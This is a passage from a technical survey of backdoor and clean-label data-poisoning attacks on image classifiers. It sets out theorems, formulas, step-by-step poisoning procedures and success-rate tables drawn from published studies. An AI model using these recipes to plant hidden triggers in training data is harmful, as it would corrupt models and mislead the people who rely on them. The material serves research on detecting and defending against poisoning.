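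½c² + ½(1 − cs)²

Clean images drop out because u·x = 0. Setting the slope to zero gives

c = s / (1 + s²)

All other weights come out as if the poisoned example had never been there, so the two models agree on every clean image.

| Strength in training, s | Weight c | Output on the poisoned example | Test trigger that moves an output from −1 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 20.2 |
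| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 20.2 |

In this calculation, the test trigger always has to be more than twice as strong as the training trigger, which is hard to achieve with real pixels. For example, a white 3 × 3 square over nine dark pixels has strength √9 = 3, and it can't get any brighter at test time.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if clean images have even a small component along u. The strength that Peinemann and colleagues require then grows with the total length of all clean images along u. If 50,000 images have an average length of 0.01 along u, the total is 500, and for outputs between −1 and 1 their formula gives a required strength above 1,000. The longest possible CIFAR-10 image, all white, has a length of √3,072 ≈ 55. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so one image might still work, though the theorem doesn't cover that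 case.

### Memorisation capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study classifiers in general and define a trigger as any function that takes an image and returns an image with the same true label. Stamping a pattern on a picture of a frog fits this definition unless the pattern hides so much of the frog that the picture no longer shows one.

The setting has two classes. The learner chooses from a set H of classifiers, which includes the true labelling rule h*, and picks one with the fewest training errors. The attacker knows h* and the distribution of images. The attacker takes images from one class, applies the trigger, and adds them to the training data with the other class's label.

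The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of images such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, H contains a classifier that gives those labels and agrees with h* on ordinary images with probability 1. Roughly, it is the number of unrelated rules the learner could store on top of its real task.

For the main theorem, Manoj and Blum consider only sets that a permitted trigger can produce from images outside the target class. If the capacity is at least 1, a successful attack exists. To reach all but a share ε of triggered images, with a chance q of failure, it needs a number of poisoned images on the order of

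(VC(H) + log(1/q)) / ε

VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. If the capacity is 0, no attack meets their definition of success. If it is k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once.

Some classifier in H fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error. When H has finite VC dimension and there are enough examples, any classifier in H that fits them all will also do well on new examples from the same source. This holds for clean and triggered images separately. The learner can therefore use any algorithm that gets every training example right.

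The formula doesn't contain the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. But it is a poor predictor of how many poisoned images are actually needed. Linear classifiers on 28 × 28 digits have a VC dimension of 785, so ε = 1% gives at least 78,500 images, times an unspecified constant, while the standard training set has 60,000. The formula is even less reliable for neural networks, because VC arguments don't explain why they generalise, as Manoj and Blum note when discussing whether their detection method would work for deep learning.

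### Where a backdoor is possible and where it isn't

If the images fill only s of the d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. For example, if fifty pixels are dark in every digit, a linear classifier can memorise at least fifty backdoors. The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that when d is large enough compared with s, a random direction is likely to work, because most of it lies outside the space that the images fill.

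The opposite case is a linear classifier whose images fill a convex region, with a nonzero probability of an image landing in any small ball inside it. Any shift of the boundary then mislabels images that really occur, so the capacity is 0.

More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps. In Manoj and Blum's example, the data are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch labels up to d times. If the true rule switches s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because two spare switches are enough to mislabel a single point, which has probability 0.

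Real images are stored as whole numbers, which makes "probability 1" a strict condition. If every possible CIFAR-10 image had some tiny chance of appearing, the capacity would be 0 for any classifier, including a deep network. The theorem would then rule out a perfect backdoor, but an attacker would accept one that mislabels one clean image in a billion.

The learner can also remove the spare capacity by limiting the length of its weights. Suppose it must give scores of at most −1 to one class and at least 1 to the other. To move an image from the first range to the second, a trigger δ must satisfy w·δ ≥ 2, so the weights w must have a length of at least 2/‖δ‖. A trigger of length 0.1 requires weights of length at least 20. If the learner caps the length below that, it can't fit the poisoned images, and the remaining training error is a sign of possible poisoning.

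### Removing poison and training robustly

Manoj and Blum also compare two defences. Filtering removes enough poisoned images to make the rest safe to train on. Robust generalisation means learning a classifier that stays correct under every permitted trigger, including ones the attacker didn't use.

They prove that a solution to either problem yields a solution to the other. A filter that keeps nearly all the clean images makes it possible to train a robust classifier, for poisoning rates up to a third. Conversely, a robust learner that tolerates a poisoning rate of 2ρ can be used to build a filter that works at ρ, for ρ up to a sixth. Intuitively, a robust classifier's predictions differ from the false labels, so comparing the two identifies the poisoned images.

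The equivalence assumes that the defender knows which triggers are permitted and can minimise the worst-case error over them, which may be computationally infeasible. Manoj and Blum tried this kind of training on handwritten digits, with small additive changes as the permitted triggers. The worst-case training error rose with the share of poisoned images, so a high error was a sign of tampering. Classifiers with a low worst-case training error were also robust on test data.

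### Images that vary in every direction

Photographs have few directions that are completely empty. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, work out what happens when clean and triggered images overlap. (This is not the Wang of *Neural Cleanse*.) In their setting each training example has a probability ρ of becoming poisoned, in which case the attacker adds a constant δ to it and sets its label to 0, whatever the label was before. The model estimates the probability of label 1, and its risk is the average gap between its estimate and the ideal one. For this kind of loss, their upper bounds are

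clean risk ≤ (r + h) / (1 − ρ)

triggered risk ≤ (r + h) / ρ

Here r is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it trained on. The quantity h measures the overlap. It is the larger of the two classes' probabilities that a clean image lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, along the trigger's direction. The bounds require that images become rarer with distance from the class average. They also require a longer trigger if it points from one class average towards the other.

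The matching lower bounds are

clean risk ≥ C₁ρg − C₂r

triggered risk ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂r

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. With m₁ as the average image of class 1, g is the lowest density of clean class 1 images in a small ball around m₁ − δ. More training data usually makes r shrink, but h and g stay the same because they depend only on the trigger and the clean images. Success therefore depends on the poisoning rate, on the trigger's length and direction, and on how the clean images are spread.

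The second upper bound divides by ρ, so it is useless when poison is rare. With ρ = 0.1% and r = 1%, it limits the triggered risk only to 10, but that risk can't exceed 1 anyway. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, a 3 × 3 patch worked 99.9% of the time at ρ = 0.1%. Peinemann and colleagues raise the same objection for a single poisoned example. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of when an attack succeeds as ρ approaches zero.

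### The best direction and the smallest trigger

For normally distributed images and a fixed poisoning rate, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where clean images vary least. They also find that an attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is above some constant times ln n, where n is the number of training examples, and fails if it is below a smaller constant times ln n.

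The logarithm comes from the overlap between two normal distributions, which falls roughly like e^(−k‖δ‖²). This overlap has to fall at least as fast as a clean model's risk, which falls like a power of 1/n, so ‖δ‖² has to grow like ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be only about 1.4 times as long.

If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, as with the dark corner pixel, a trigger of any length above zero in that direction can be learned. Wang and colleagues use this to explain triggers that people can't see. However, the learner must be able to use very large weights, and saving the image erases any change of less than half a brightness level.

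Peinemann and colleagues point out that "succeeds" has a loose meaning here. It means that the clean and triggered risks both stay within some constant factor of a clean model's risk as n grows. If the clean model's risk is 1% and the factor is 50, a triggered risk of 50% would count as success.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 points from two normal distributions in the plane, at a 20% poisoning rate. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered points, and the error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger lay in the direction of least variance. But that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, so the simulation can't separate the effect of low variance from the effect of the angle.

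Raising the pixel value of a square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30 increased the attack success rate on a ResNet from 87% to 99%. Warps and two other less visible triggers also changed low-variance dimensions more than the BadNets patch did. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that those triggers work because they change those dimensions.

### Stronger training triggers can backfire

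Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, and conclude that a longer trigger makes a better attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the test trigger fixed, like a sticker of a given size, and varies only the training trigger. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then falls.

The table for a single poisoned example already has this shape: c is largest at s = 1 and as small at 10 as at 0.1. A strong training trigger needs only a small weight to fit its label, and a small weight does little for a weaker trigger later. For linear models with squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive a weight along the trigger of approximately

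as / (b + ds²)

where a, b and d are positive and don't depend on s. They assume roughly as many examples as dimensions, which suits small image datasets better than assuming unlimited data. Clean accuracy keeps rising with s, because poisoned images that are easy to fit interfere less with the rest.

They saw the same pattern, averaged over 25 runs, in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2 × 2 corner trigger and 5% poison. The pattern also fits experiments by Chen and colleagues, who used faint glasses as the trigger in training and opaque ones in the attack. Flynn and colleagues confirm, both in their linear theory and in the ResNet, that the direction of least variance is best.

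Seddik and Seddik reach the same conclusion in their formulas, although they write that high-variance directions take less effort to attack. Their neuron, which can square a filter's output, shows why trigger strength matters more when features are learned. In a linear model, such as the score model in the last section, the trigger's effect on the score grows with the square of its strength. With the squared feature, both the learned weight and the response to the trigger grow with the square of the strength, so the effect grows with the fourth power. Doubling the strength of a weak trigger therefore multiplies its effect by 16 instead of 4.

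Even so, the success rate in their model cannot reach 100%. If the clean model is 93% accurate and poison is rare, the maximum is about 98.5%, because ordinary variation still puts some triggered images on the wrong side of the boundary.

### A stamp in a convolutional network

Most of these results concern a constant pattern that the attacker adds to the image, whereas a stamp replaces the pixels it covers. On an image with an additive trigger δ, a filter with weights w that covers exactly the masked pixels returns w·x + w·δ, which varies with the original pixels x. On a stamped image it always returns w·p, where p is the stamp's pattern. Because the stamp removes the variation underneath it, triggered images overlap less with clean ones than in the additive theory. The theory therefore probably underestimates how easily a network can learn a stamped trigger, at least when the stamp doesn't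 cover the object.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) do analyse replacement. They follow gradient descent instead of assuming that the learner finds the best fit. In their model, an image consists of separate blocks. One block contains one of K possible features that reveal the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise block with a fixed pattern v and changes the label. The network applies the same filters to every block, cubes the small responses, and adds all the responses together.

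Li and Liu describe training as a race. Each feature appears in about n/K of the n images, and the trigger appears in all the poisoned ones. If features have length 1, the network learns the trigger sooner than the features by a factor of about

K × (number of poisoned images) × ‖v‖³ / n

With 50,000 images and 1,000 features, each feature appears in 50 images. If 50 poisoned images carried a trigger of length 1, the network would learn the trigger at the same time as a feature. With a trigger of length 2, it would learn the trigger in an eighth of that time. Li and Liu prove that, with high probability, the network ends up accurate on clean images and gives triggered images the target label. The same network trained on clean data almost never gives triggered images that label.

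In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% of the training images poisoned, the loss on stamped images did fall faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five passes through the data. Li and Liu also varied the training set size in experiments on handwritten digits. The image counts below are calculated from their training set sizes and poisoning rates.

| Training images | Lowest tested rate with over 95% success | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
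| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | none up to 10% | – | – |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 96.3% |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 | 95.5% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 99.3% |

With training sets of 4,000 images or more, the attack needed a roughly constant number of poisoned images rather than a constant share, which is consistent with Manoj and Blum's theorem. The exception was the smallest set, where 200 poisoned images reached only 69%. The network trained on that set may have had too few weight updates, because a smaller set gives fewer updates per pass.

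The theory is less accurate about how fast the network learns the trigger. With 10,000 images, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% should have cut the learning time to a fifth, but the time until the success rate stayed above 95% only halved.

Li and Liu's model is the closest of these to a real convolutional network, but it still differs greatly from one. It has only one trained layer, its blocks don't overlap, and the trigger is orthogonal to every useful feature. Each block must also contain far more than (nP²K)² values, where n is the number of training images, P the number of blocks and K the number of features. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even three blocks and one feature would require more than 200 billion values per block, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

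## Why correct labels weaken the stamp, and how harder images restore it

False labels make a stamp easy to learn, but they also make the poisoned images easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images carried a stamp and a false label. They then ranked the images by loss, which is high when the classifier gives the label a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average.

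Most of the other 280 or so were ordinary photographs that the small classifier got wrong, so a person still has to look at each image and decide whether its label fits.

The test also depends on the 1,024 trusted images being clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a different detector, which uses 100 trusted images, caught 99.95% of stamped images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned.

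### Label consistency

Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent, or clean-label, if every poisoned training image appears correctly labelled to a person. The condition concerns only the label, so a photograph of a bird with a bright checkerboard in the corner meets this condition if its label is "bird".

Correct labels make human inspection much less useful. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with changed labels, but did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the image. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the 48 professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels.

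### Why a correct label leaves the stamp little to do

The simplest label-consistent attack is to stamp images that already belong to the target class and leave their labels alone. The score model, z = s(x) + w·t, shows why this works badly. A network that recognises birds might give a bird s(x) = +5, a probability of 99.3% before the stamp adds anything. With t = 1 and w = 0, the slope on w has size

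1 / (1 + e⁵) = 0.0067

For the stamped frog with the false label, s(x) was −5 and the slope was 0.993. This slope is about 148 times the slope for a stamped bird, so it would take about 148 stamped birds to change w as much as one relabelled frog does. By this measure, replacing 75 relabelled images would take about 11,000 stamped birds, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of birds.

The gap widens during training because every increase in w makes the stamped birds easier to classify. If s(x) stays fixed and training takes very small steps, the time needed to reach w = 5 is proportional to 5 + eˢ⁺⁵ − eˢ. At w = 5, the stamp cancels the score of a clean frog with s(x) = −5.

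| s(x) of the stamped training image | Probability of "bird" without the stamp | Slope on w at the start | Time to reach w = 5, compared with the relabelled frog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 3,650 times |
| +2 | 88% | 0.12 | 183 times |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 25 times |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 4 times |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 1 |

These figures exaggerate the difference early in training. An untrained network gives every image a score near 0, so the slope starts at about 0.5 for both stamped birds and relabelled frogs. The stamp can therefore gain some weight before the network has learned what birds look like.

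In experiments, the attack had only a weak effect. Turner and colleagues stamped up to 1,250 images, or 25% of a CIFAR-10 class, and repeated this for each of the ten classes. Even at 25%, only one class had an attack success rate above 50%. With false labels, 75 images had been enough for a very effective attack.

In the table's last row, the slope is large because the network's score for the content does not match the label. The attacker can create that mismatch by changing either the image or the label, so a correctly labelled bird that the network mistakes for a frog changes w as much as a frog labelled "bird". To keep the labels correct, the attacker therefore needs images that a person recognises but a network gets wrong. Guo and colleagues call this "suppression of discriminant features", one of three routes they list to a clean-label backdoor. The other two use stronger triggers or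 poisoned images whose internal features resemble those of triggered ones.

### Moving the image towards another class

The first method of Turner and colleagues uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image, and training makes these images hard to distinguish from real ones. The possible lists form the latent space, and moving gradually from one list to another smoothly changes the first image into the second.

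Let x₁ be an image from the target class and x₂ an image from a different class. The attacker first searches for the lists that reproduce them most closely:

zᵢ = arg min ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂

The search takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The attacker then generates an image from a mixture of the two lists:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

At τ = 0 this is a reconstruction of x₁, and at τ = 1 it is a reconstruction of x₂. (The paper prints the formula with τ and 1 − τ swapped, but its pictures match the version here.) The reconstructions are approximate, so even τ = 0 changes the image a little. Finally, the attacker stamps x and gives it the label of x₁.

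A small τ leaves the bird recognisable but adds some of the frog. Larger values made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible, so Turner and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2.

### Perturbing the image before stamping it

The second method changes the pixels directly. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier with parameters θ and looks for the nearby image on which its loss is highest:

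x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, which is also the target label, and ε limits the size of the change. The norm ‖·‖ₚ can be the Euclidean size or the largest change to any single number. The search takes 100 small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Whenever a step leaves the permitted range, the software moves the image back to the nearest point within it.

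Turner and colleagues limited each perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5.4. Every perturbed image they inspected at this limit still matched its label.

The result is an adversarial example meant to cause an error during training rather than in a finished network. The victim's network does not exist yet, so the attacker computes the example on another network. This can work because images that fool one network often fool others.

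The perturbation is not the trigger. It differs from image to image, and the attacker adds it only to the training images. The stamp goes on afterwards and is the same on all of them:

in training: T(x_adv) with its correct label, where x belongs to the target class

at test time: T(x), where x is an ordinary image from any other class

A test image therefore contains the stamp and no perturbation.

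### How many images the attacks need

With only 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the target class, the perturbation attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the ten classes. Stamping unaltered images was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Neither new attack had an apparent effect on clean accuracy, which was 87% without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and 92% with it.

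Turner and colleagues also applied the loss-based screening to their own poisoned images. They found no clearly mislabelled images among the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss from each new attack. A high loss can still lead a person to inspect such an image, but its label gives them no reason to remove it.

The perturbation worked better than the GAN, especially when the attacker allowed large changes. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because the GAN's interpolated images are blurry. A network can fit a blurry image by linking the stamp only weakly to the label, since the image has few other strong features. But test images are sharp, and a weak link can't override a clearly visible frog.

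The score model shows the same effect. If blurring leaves s(x) = 0, training increases w little beyond 5, because the stamped image already has a 99.3% probability of being classified as a bird. Stamping a clear frog with s(x) = −5 then raises its bird probability to only 50%. If the perturbed image instead has s(x) = −5 in training, w has to reach 10 to fit it equally well, and stamping the clear frog raises its bird probability to 99.3%.

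To test this explanation, Turner and colleagues added random noise to images of dogs before stamping them. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot of noise ruined it. Both results fit the explanation, since light noise makes a dog harder to classify and heavy noise hides it completely.

### What happens to the loss during training

If harder images force the network to use the stamp, removing the stamp from a poisoned training image should make the network get that image wrong. Turner and colleagues tested this by recording the loss on 300 perturbed and stamped images of cars throughout training, with and without the stamp.

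With the stamp, the loss was similar to that of clean images and often much lower. Without the stamp, it stayed high through the end of training, about 100 passes through the data. The other nine classes gave the same result. In the score model, s(x) stayed low for these images and the stamp supplied nearly all of the score.

Some defences treat an unusually low loss as a sign of poisoning, the reverse of the screening test. They use a classifier trained on the poisoned set, which has learned the trigger and so fits triggered images easily, whereas the screening test uses one trained only on clean images. This rule is unreliable when the attack has no trigger. In a test by Zeng and colleagues with falsely labelled images, a selection based on it was only 69% clean, compared with 83% for a random selection.

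### Making the stamp fainter

A correct label doesn't hide the stamp, and Li and colleagues object that the trigger in both methods is still noticeable. Because the stamp is visible, Turner and colleagues also tried a fainter version, which adds a fixed amplitude to each pixel where the pattern is white and subtracts it where the pattern is black.

With an amplitude of 16, the four corner values from the earlier example, 110, 120, 150 and 160, become 126, 104, 134 and 176. The Euclidean size of the change is 32, compared with 259 for the stamp. This version is an additive trigger, because the new values still depend on the original ones. With an amplitude of 255, clipping turns every affected value into 0 or 255, which reproduces the original black-and-white stamp.

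Turner and colleagues compared trigger amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255 on the "dog" class. All four triggers worked with 300 poisoned images, but the fainter ones failed with 75. The success rate rose steadily as the amplitude increased from 16 to 32 to 64, but raising it to 255 made little difference.

The attacker can also train with a faint stamp and use the full one at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with glasses. Whenever the trigger with amplitude 16 succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full stamp succeeded on nearly 100%.

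### One corner or four

Those last results come from networks trained with augmentation, which had been a serious problem for a stamp in one corner. The random crops shifted each image by up to two pixels. If all 25 shifts are equally likely, a 3 × 3 stamp in the corner stays whole in only 9 of them. Mirroring also moves it to the other side half the time. The stamp therefore appears in its original place and orientation in about one of every 50 training presentations, but it always appears that way in the attacker's test images.

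The four-corner stamp described earlier avoids this, because any such shift leaves at least one of its copies whole.

For the "frog" class, the one-corner and four-corner stamps worked about equally well without data augmentation. With augmentation, the one-corner stamp became almost useless, while the four-corner stamp worked better. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmentation makes the ordinary images harder to learn, which encourages the network to rely on the stamp. An attack using the four-corner stamp at amplitude 16 succeeded with 300 perturbed images.

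### When the whole class carries the stamp

Poisoning more images usually makes the attack more effective, but a class poisoning rate of 100% makes the backdoor easy to detect. When Turner and colleagues perturbed and stamped all 5,000 images of a class, the network misclassified every clean test image of that class because it had learned to recognise the class by the stamp alone. This failure lowers test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a tenth, and any user who checked the accuracy of each class would notice it.

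The perturbation is probably not the cause. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) describes a network that still classified clean test images accurately after training only on images with adversarial perturbations of up to 16 levels. A network can therefore learn a class from perturbed images when there is no stamp to use as a shortcut. At lower poisoning rates, the clean images of the target class help the attacker by making the network learn what the class looks like.

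### Later tests of the same attack

The attack is sensitive to its set-up. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt it with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a stamp in one corner. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Their success rates are the share of trials in which the attack worked, and each trial used its own poisoned network and a randomly chosen test image.

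| Set-up | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 86% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim network | 80% |
| Limit halved to 8 levels | 10% |
| Normalised and augmented training images | 1% |
| 5 × 5 stamp | 97% |
| 8 × 8 stamp | 100% |
| 3 × 3 stamp with a different pattern | 2% |

The collapse under augmentation agrees with Turner and colleagues' one-corner result. The result for the halved limit is harder to interpret because the limit applied to the whole stamped image, so halving it weakened both the stamp and the perturbation.

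Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned. With 200 poisoned images out of 20,000, the success rate was 4%, and with 500 out of 50,000, it was 92%. The number of poisoned images evidently matters as well as their share, although the smaller set also gave the network fewer training steps.

More recent figures are lower. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 23% with 500 poisoned images and the attack's published settings, well below what Turner and colleagues reported for 300. With 20 images and a limit of 10 levels, the rate was below 1%, which is unsurprising because Turner and colleagues had already found that faint stamps fail with 75 images.

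### What the attacker needs to know

In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has data from the same source. They consider this realistic because many people use the same standard networks and public datasets. The attacker doesn't run the training but must be able to replace images in the target class.

They also tested attackers who know less. One trains the separate classifier on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10, and uses a VGG-style network although the victim is a ResNet. Adversarial examples transfer relatively poorly between these architectures. The attack became weaker but still did much better than stamping unaltered images. Another attacker has no generative model and blends the pixels of each image with those of a CINIC-10 image. This was less effective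 than using the GAN but better than leaving the images unaltered.

An attacker can leave the photographs unaltered and choose the ones already hard to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes several ways to find them, such as picking the images with the highest loss in a clean model. This method requires training data for every class.

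Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, assume an attacker who has only the images of the target class. This attacker runs them through a publicly available pre-trained network and compares the resulting features. Each image's score is its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class, and the attacker stamps the images with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 class and a ResNet-18, this choice made a large difference:

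| Images stamped | Share of the class | Success with random images | Success with hard images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 5% | 31% | 86% |
| 500 | 10% | 45% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 78% | 99% |

This comparison supports the explanation more directly than the perturbation experiments do, because the two sets of images differ only in how typical they are of their class. The random column also shows that plain stamping can work much better than it did for Turner and colleagues, at least for this class and network.

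On German traffic signs, stamping random images succeeded only about 6% of the time at all three rates, and choosing hard images raised this to at most 21%. Clean accuracy was 99%. Traffic signs of one type look much alike, so the class may contain few images hard enough to make the network depend on the stamp.

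## Clean-label triggers designed in advance or by optimisation

Hard images make a plain stamp more effective because the network can learn little else from them. Without changing which photographs are used, an attacker can also design a trigger that a network learns despite the correct labels, or keep the trigger out of the training data altogether. These methods differ in what the attacker designs and needs.

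| What the attacker designs | What the attacker needs | Is the trigger in the training images? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed signal, chosen by judgement | Some images of the target class | Yes, faintly |
| Images with the internal features of stamped ones | The victim's pre-trained network, images of two classes | No |
| A signal optimised on a surrogate model | Data and computing time for the surrogate | Yes, faintly |
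| A signal derived from a formula | Some images of the target class | Yes, faintly |
| A change inside an image generator | A surrogate model and control of the generator | Yes, faintly |
| False labels for images that share a natural feature | A view of the training images and control of some labels | Only as a natural feature |

The last method isn't clean-label, but it marks the boundary of the subject.

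### A fixed signal in many images

The first clean-label backdoor dates from 2018. According to Guo and colleagues, it set the blue value of one pixel to 0 in every training image of the target class, and the network then failed to recognise clean images of that class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a signal to only some images of the target class, so that the signal would be sufficient but not necessary for the target label.

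For traffic signs, they added a sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the row, j the column, m the width of the image, f the number of waves across it and Δ the strength. The row doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the pattern is vertical stripes. With Δ = 20, f = 6 and a width of 32, the first four columns change by +18.5, +14.1, −7.7 and −20 levels. Over a whole colour image, the Euclidean size of the change is about 784, more than twice the limit of 300 that Turner and colleagues put on their perturbations. The stripes are still hard to see because no single value changes by more than 20.

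For handwritten digits, they used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which brightens the image gradually from left to right. These images have a nearly uniform dark background, on which a network can easily detect a ramp. In their tests, the ramp did not suit the more textured photographs of traffic signs. The attacker therefore needs some idea of what the images look like, though no knowledge of the network.

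The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Barni and colleagues altered 20% to 40% of the target digit's images, or roughly 1,200 to 2,400, and report that success falls quickly when the altered share drops below 20%. The table shows results for two target digits, with a ramp of strength 30 in training and two strengths at test time.

| Share of the class poisoned | "2", test strength 30 | "2", test strength 80 | "4", test strength 30 | "4", test strength 80 |
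| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 77% | 93% | 23% | 44% |
| 30% | 71% | 92% | 67% | 90% |
| 40% | 85% | 97% | 69% | 92% |

Traffic signs were harder to attack. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of a class, about 200 images, and found that raising the share made little difference. When the target was a danger sign, success ranged from 26% with the weakest test signal to 78% with the strongest. These figures average only the seven classes, out of fifteen, on which the attack worked best, so they overstate its success across all the classes.

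A later attack replaced the sine wave with a faint reflection, like one in a photograph taken through a window. Guo and colleagues report that it succeeded 91% of the time with 20% of the class poisoned, compared with 73% for Barni and colleagues' signal on the same task.

### Feature collision with one chosen image

Two images with nearly the same features in a network's second-to-last layer get nearly the same scores, however different they look. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a network misclassify one particular test image, such as a photograph of a fish that should come out as "dog". The attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog and searches for

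p = arg min ‖f(x) − f(s)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features, s is the chosen fish and β sets how closely the result must resemble b. The poisoned image p looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". To fit that label, the network has to assign "dog" to features that almost match the fish's.

This attack has no trigger. The attacker doesn't touch the fish at test time, and no other fish is supposed to change class.

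When the victim retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, one poisoned image was enough to cause the intended misclassification in all 1,099 trials. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. Shafahi and colleagues note that these conditions were unusually favourable to the attack. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every label.

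A single poisoned image did not have this effect when the victim retrained all the layers. When only the last layer was retrained, the boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the poisoned image. With all the layers retrained, the boundary barely moved, because training changed the early filters instead, until the poisoned dog had the features of a dog again. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisoned images and faintly overlaying the test image on each, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%.

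The attacker also has to know f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports that feature collision is reliable when the attacker can see inside the victim's network, but that different networks compute different features. It instead uses several substitute networks and surrounds the test image's features with those of several poisoned images. A linear layer gives any weighted average of points the same weighted average of their scores, so if it puts all the surrounding points in one of two classes, it puts any point between them in that class too.

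### A stamp that never appears in training

Saha and colleagues turned feature collision into a backdoor by replacing the single test image with stamped images of a source class. Let s be a photograph from that class and b one from the target class. The attacker solves

z = arg min ‖f(z) − f(T(s))‖², with no pixel value of z more than ε away from b

With ε = 16, z looks like b and has a correct label, but the last layer receives almost the same input from it as from a stamped frog labelled "bird". In the score model, z has a low content score and a high stamp signal, so the slope on w is nearly as large as in a relabelled attack.

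One z matches one stamped photograph, and the attack has to work on new photographs with the stamp in new places. Saha and colleagues therefore compute many poisoned images together:

1. Start from K photographs of the target class.
2. Draw K source photographs at random and stamp each in a random position.
3. Pair each poisoned image with a stamped one that has similar features, using each stamped image once.
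4. Move every poisoned image a small step towards its partner's features, then bring it back within ε of its original.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new photographs and positions.

The experiments used pairs of ImageNet classes, with only the last layer of AlexNet retrained. The stamp was a random coloured patch of 30 × 30 pixels. With two classes, the success rate is the share of stamped source images that the network misclassifies. The table compares the hidden stamp with visible stamps and false labels, for different numbers of poisoned images added to 800 clean images of the target class.

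| Poisoned images | Hidden stamp, correct labels | Visible stamp, false labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Hiding the stamp barely reduced the attack's success here, as expected from the score model when the victim's features stay fixed. With pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 800 poisoned images and an 8 × 8 stamp in the corner, the attack succeeded 82% of the time.

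The attack succeeded 37% of the time with a 15 × 15 patch and 88% with a 60 × 60 patch, though the larger patch may also have hidden the object. Doubling ε from 16 to 32 raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

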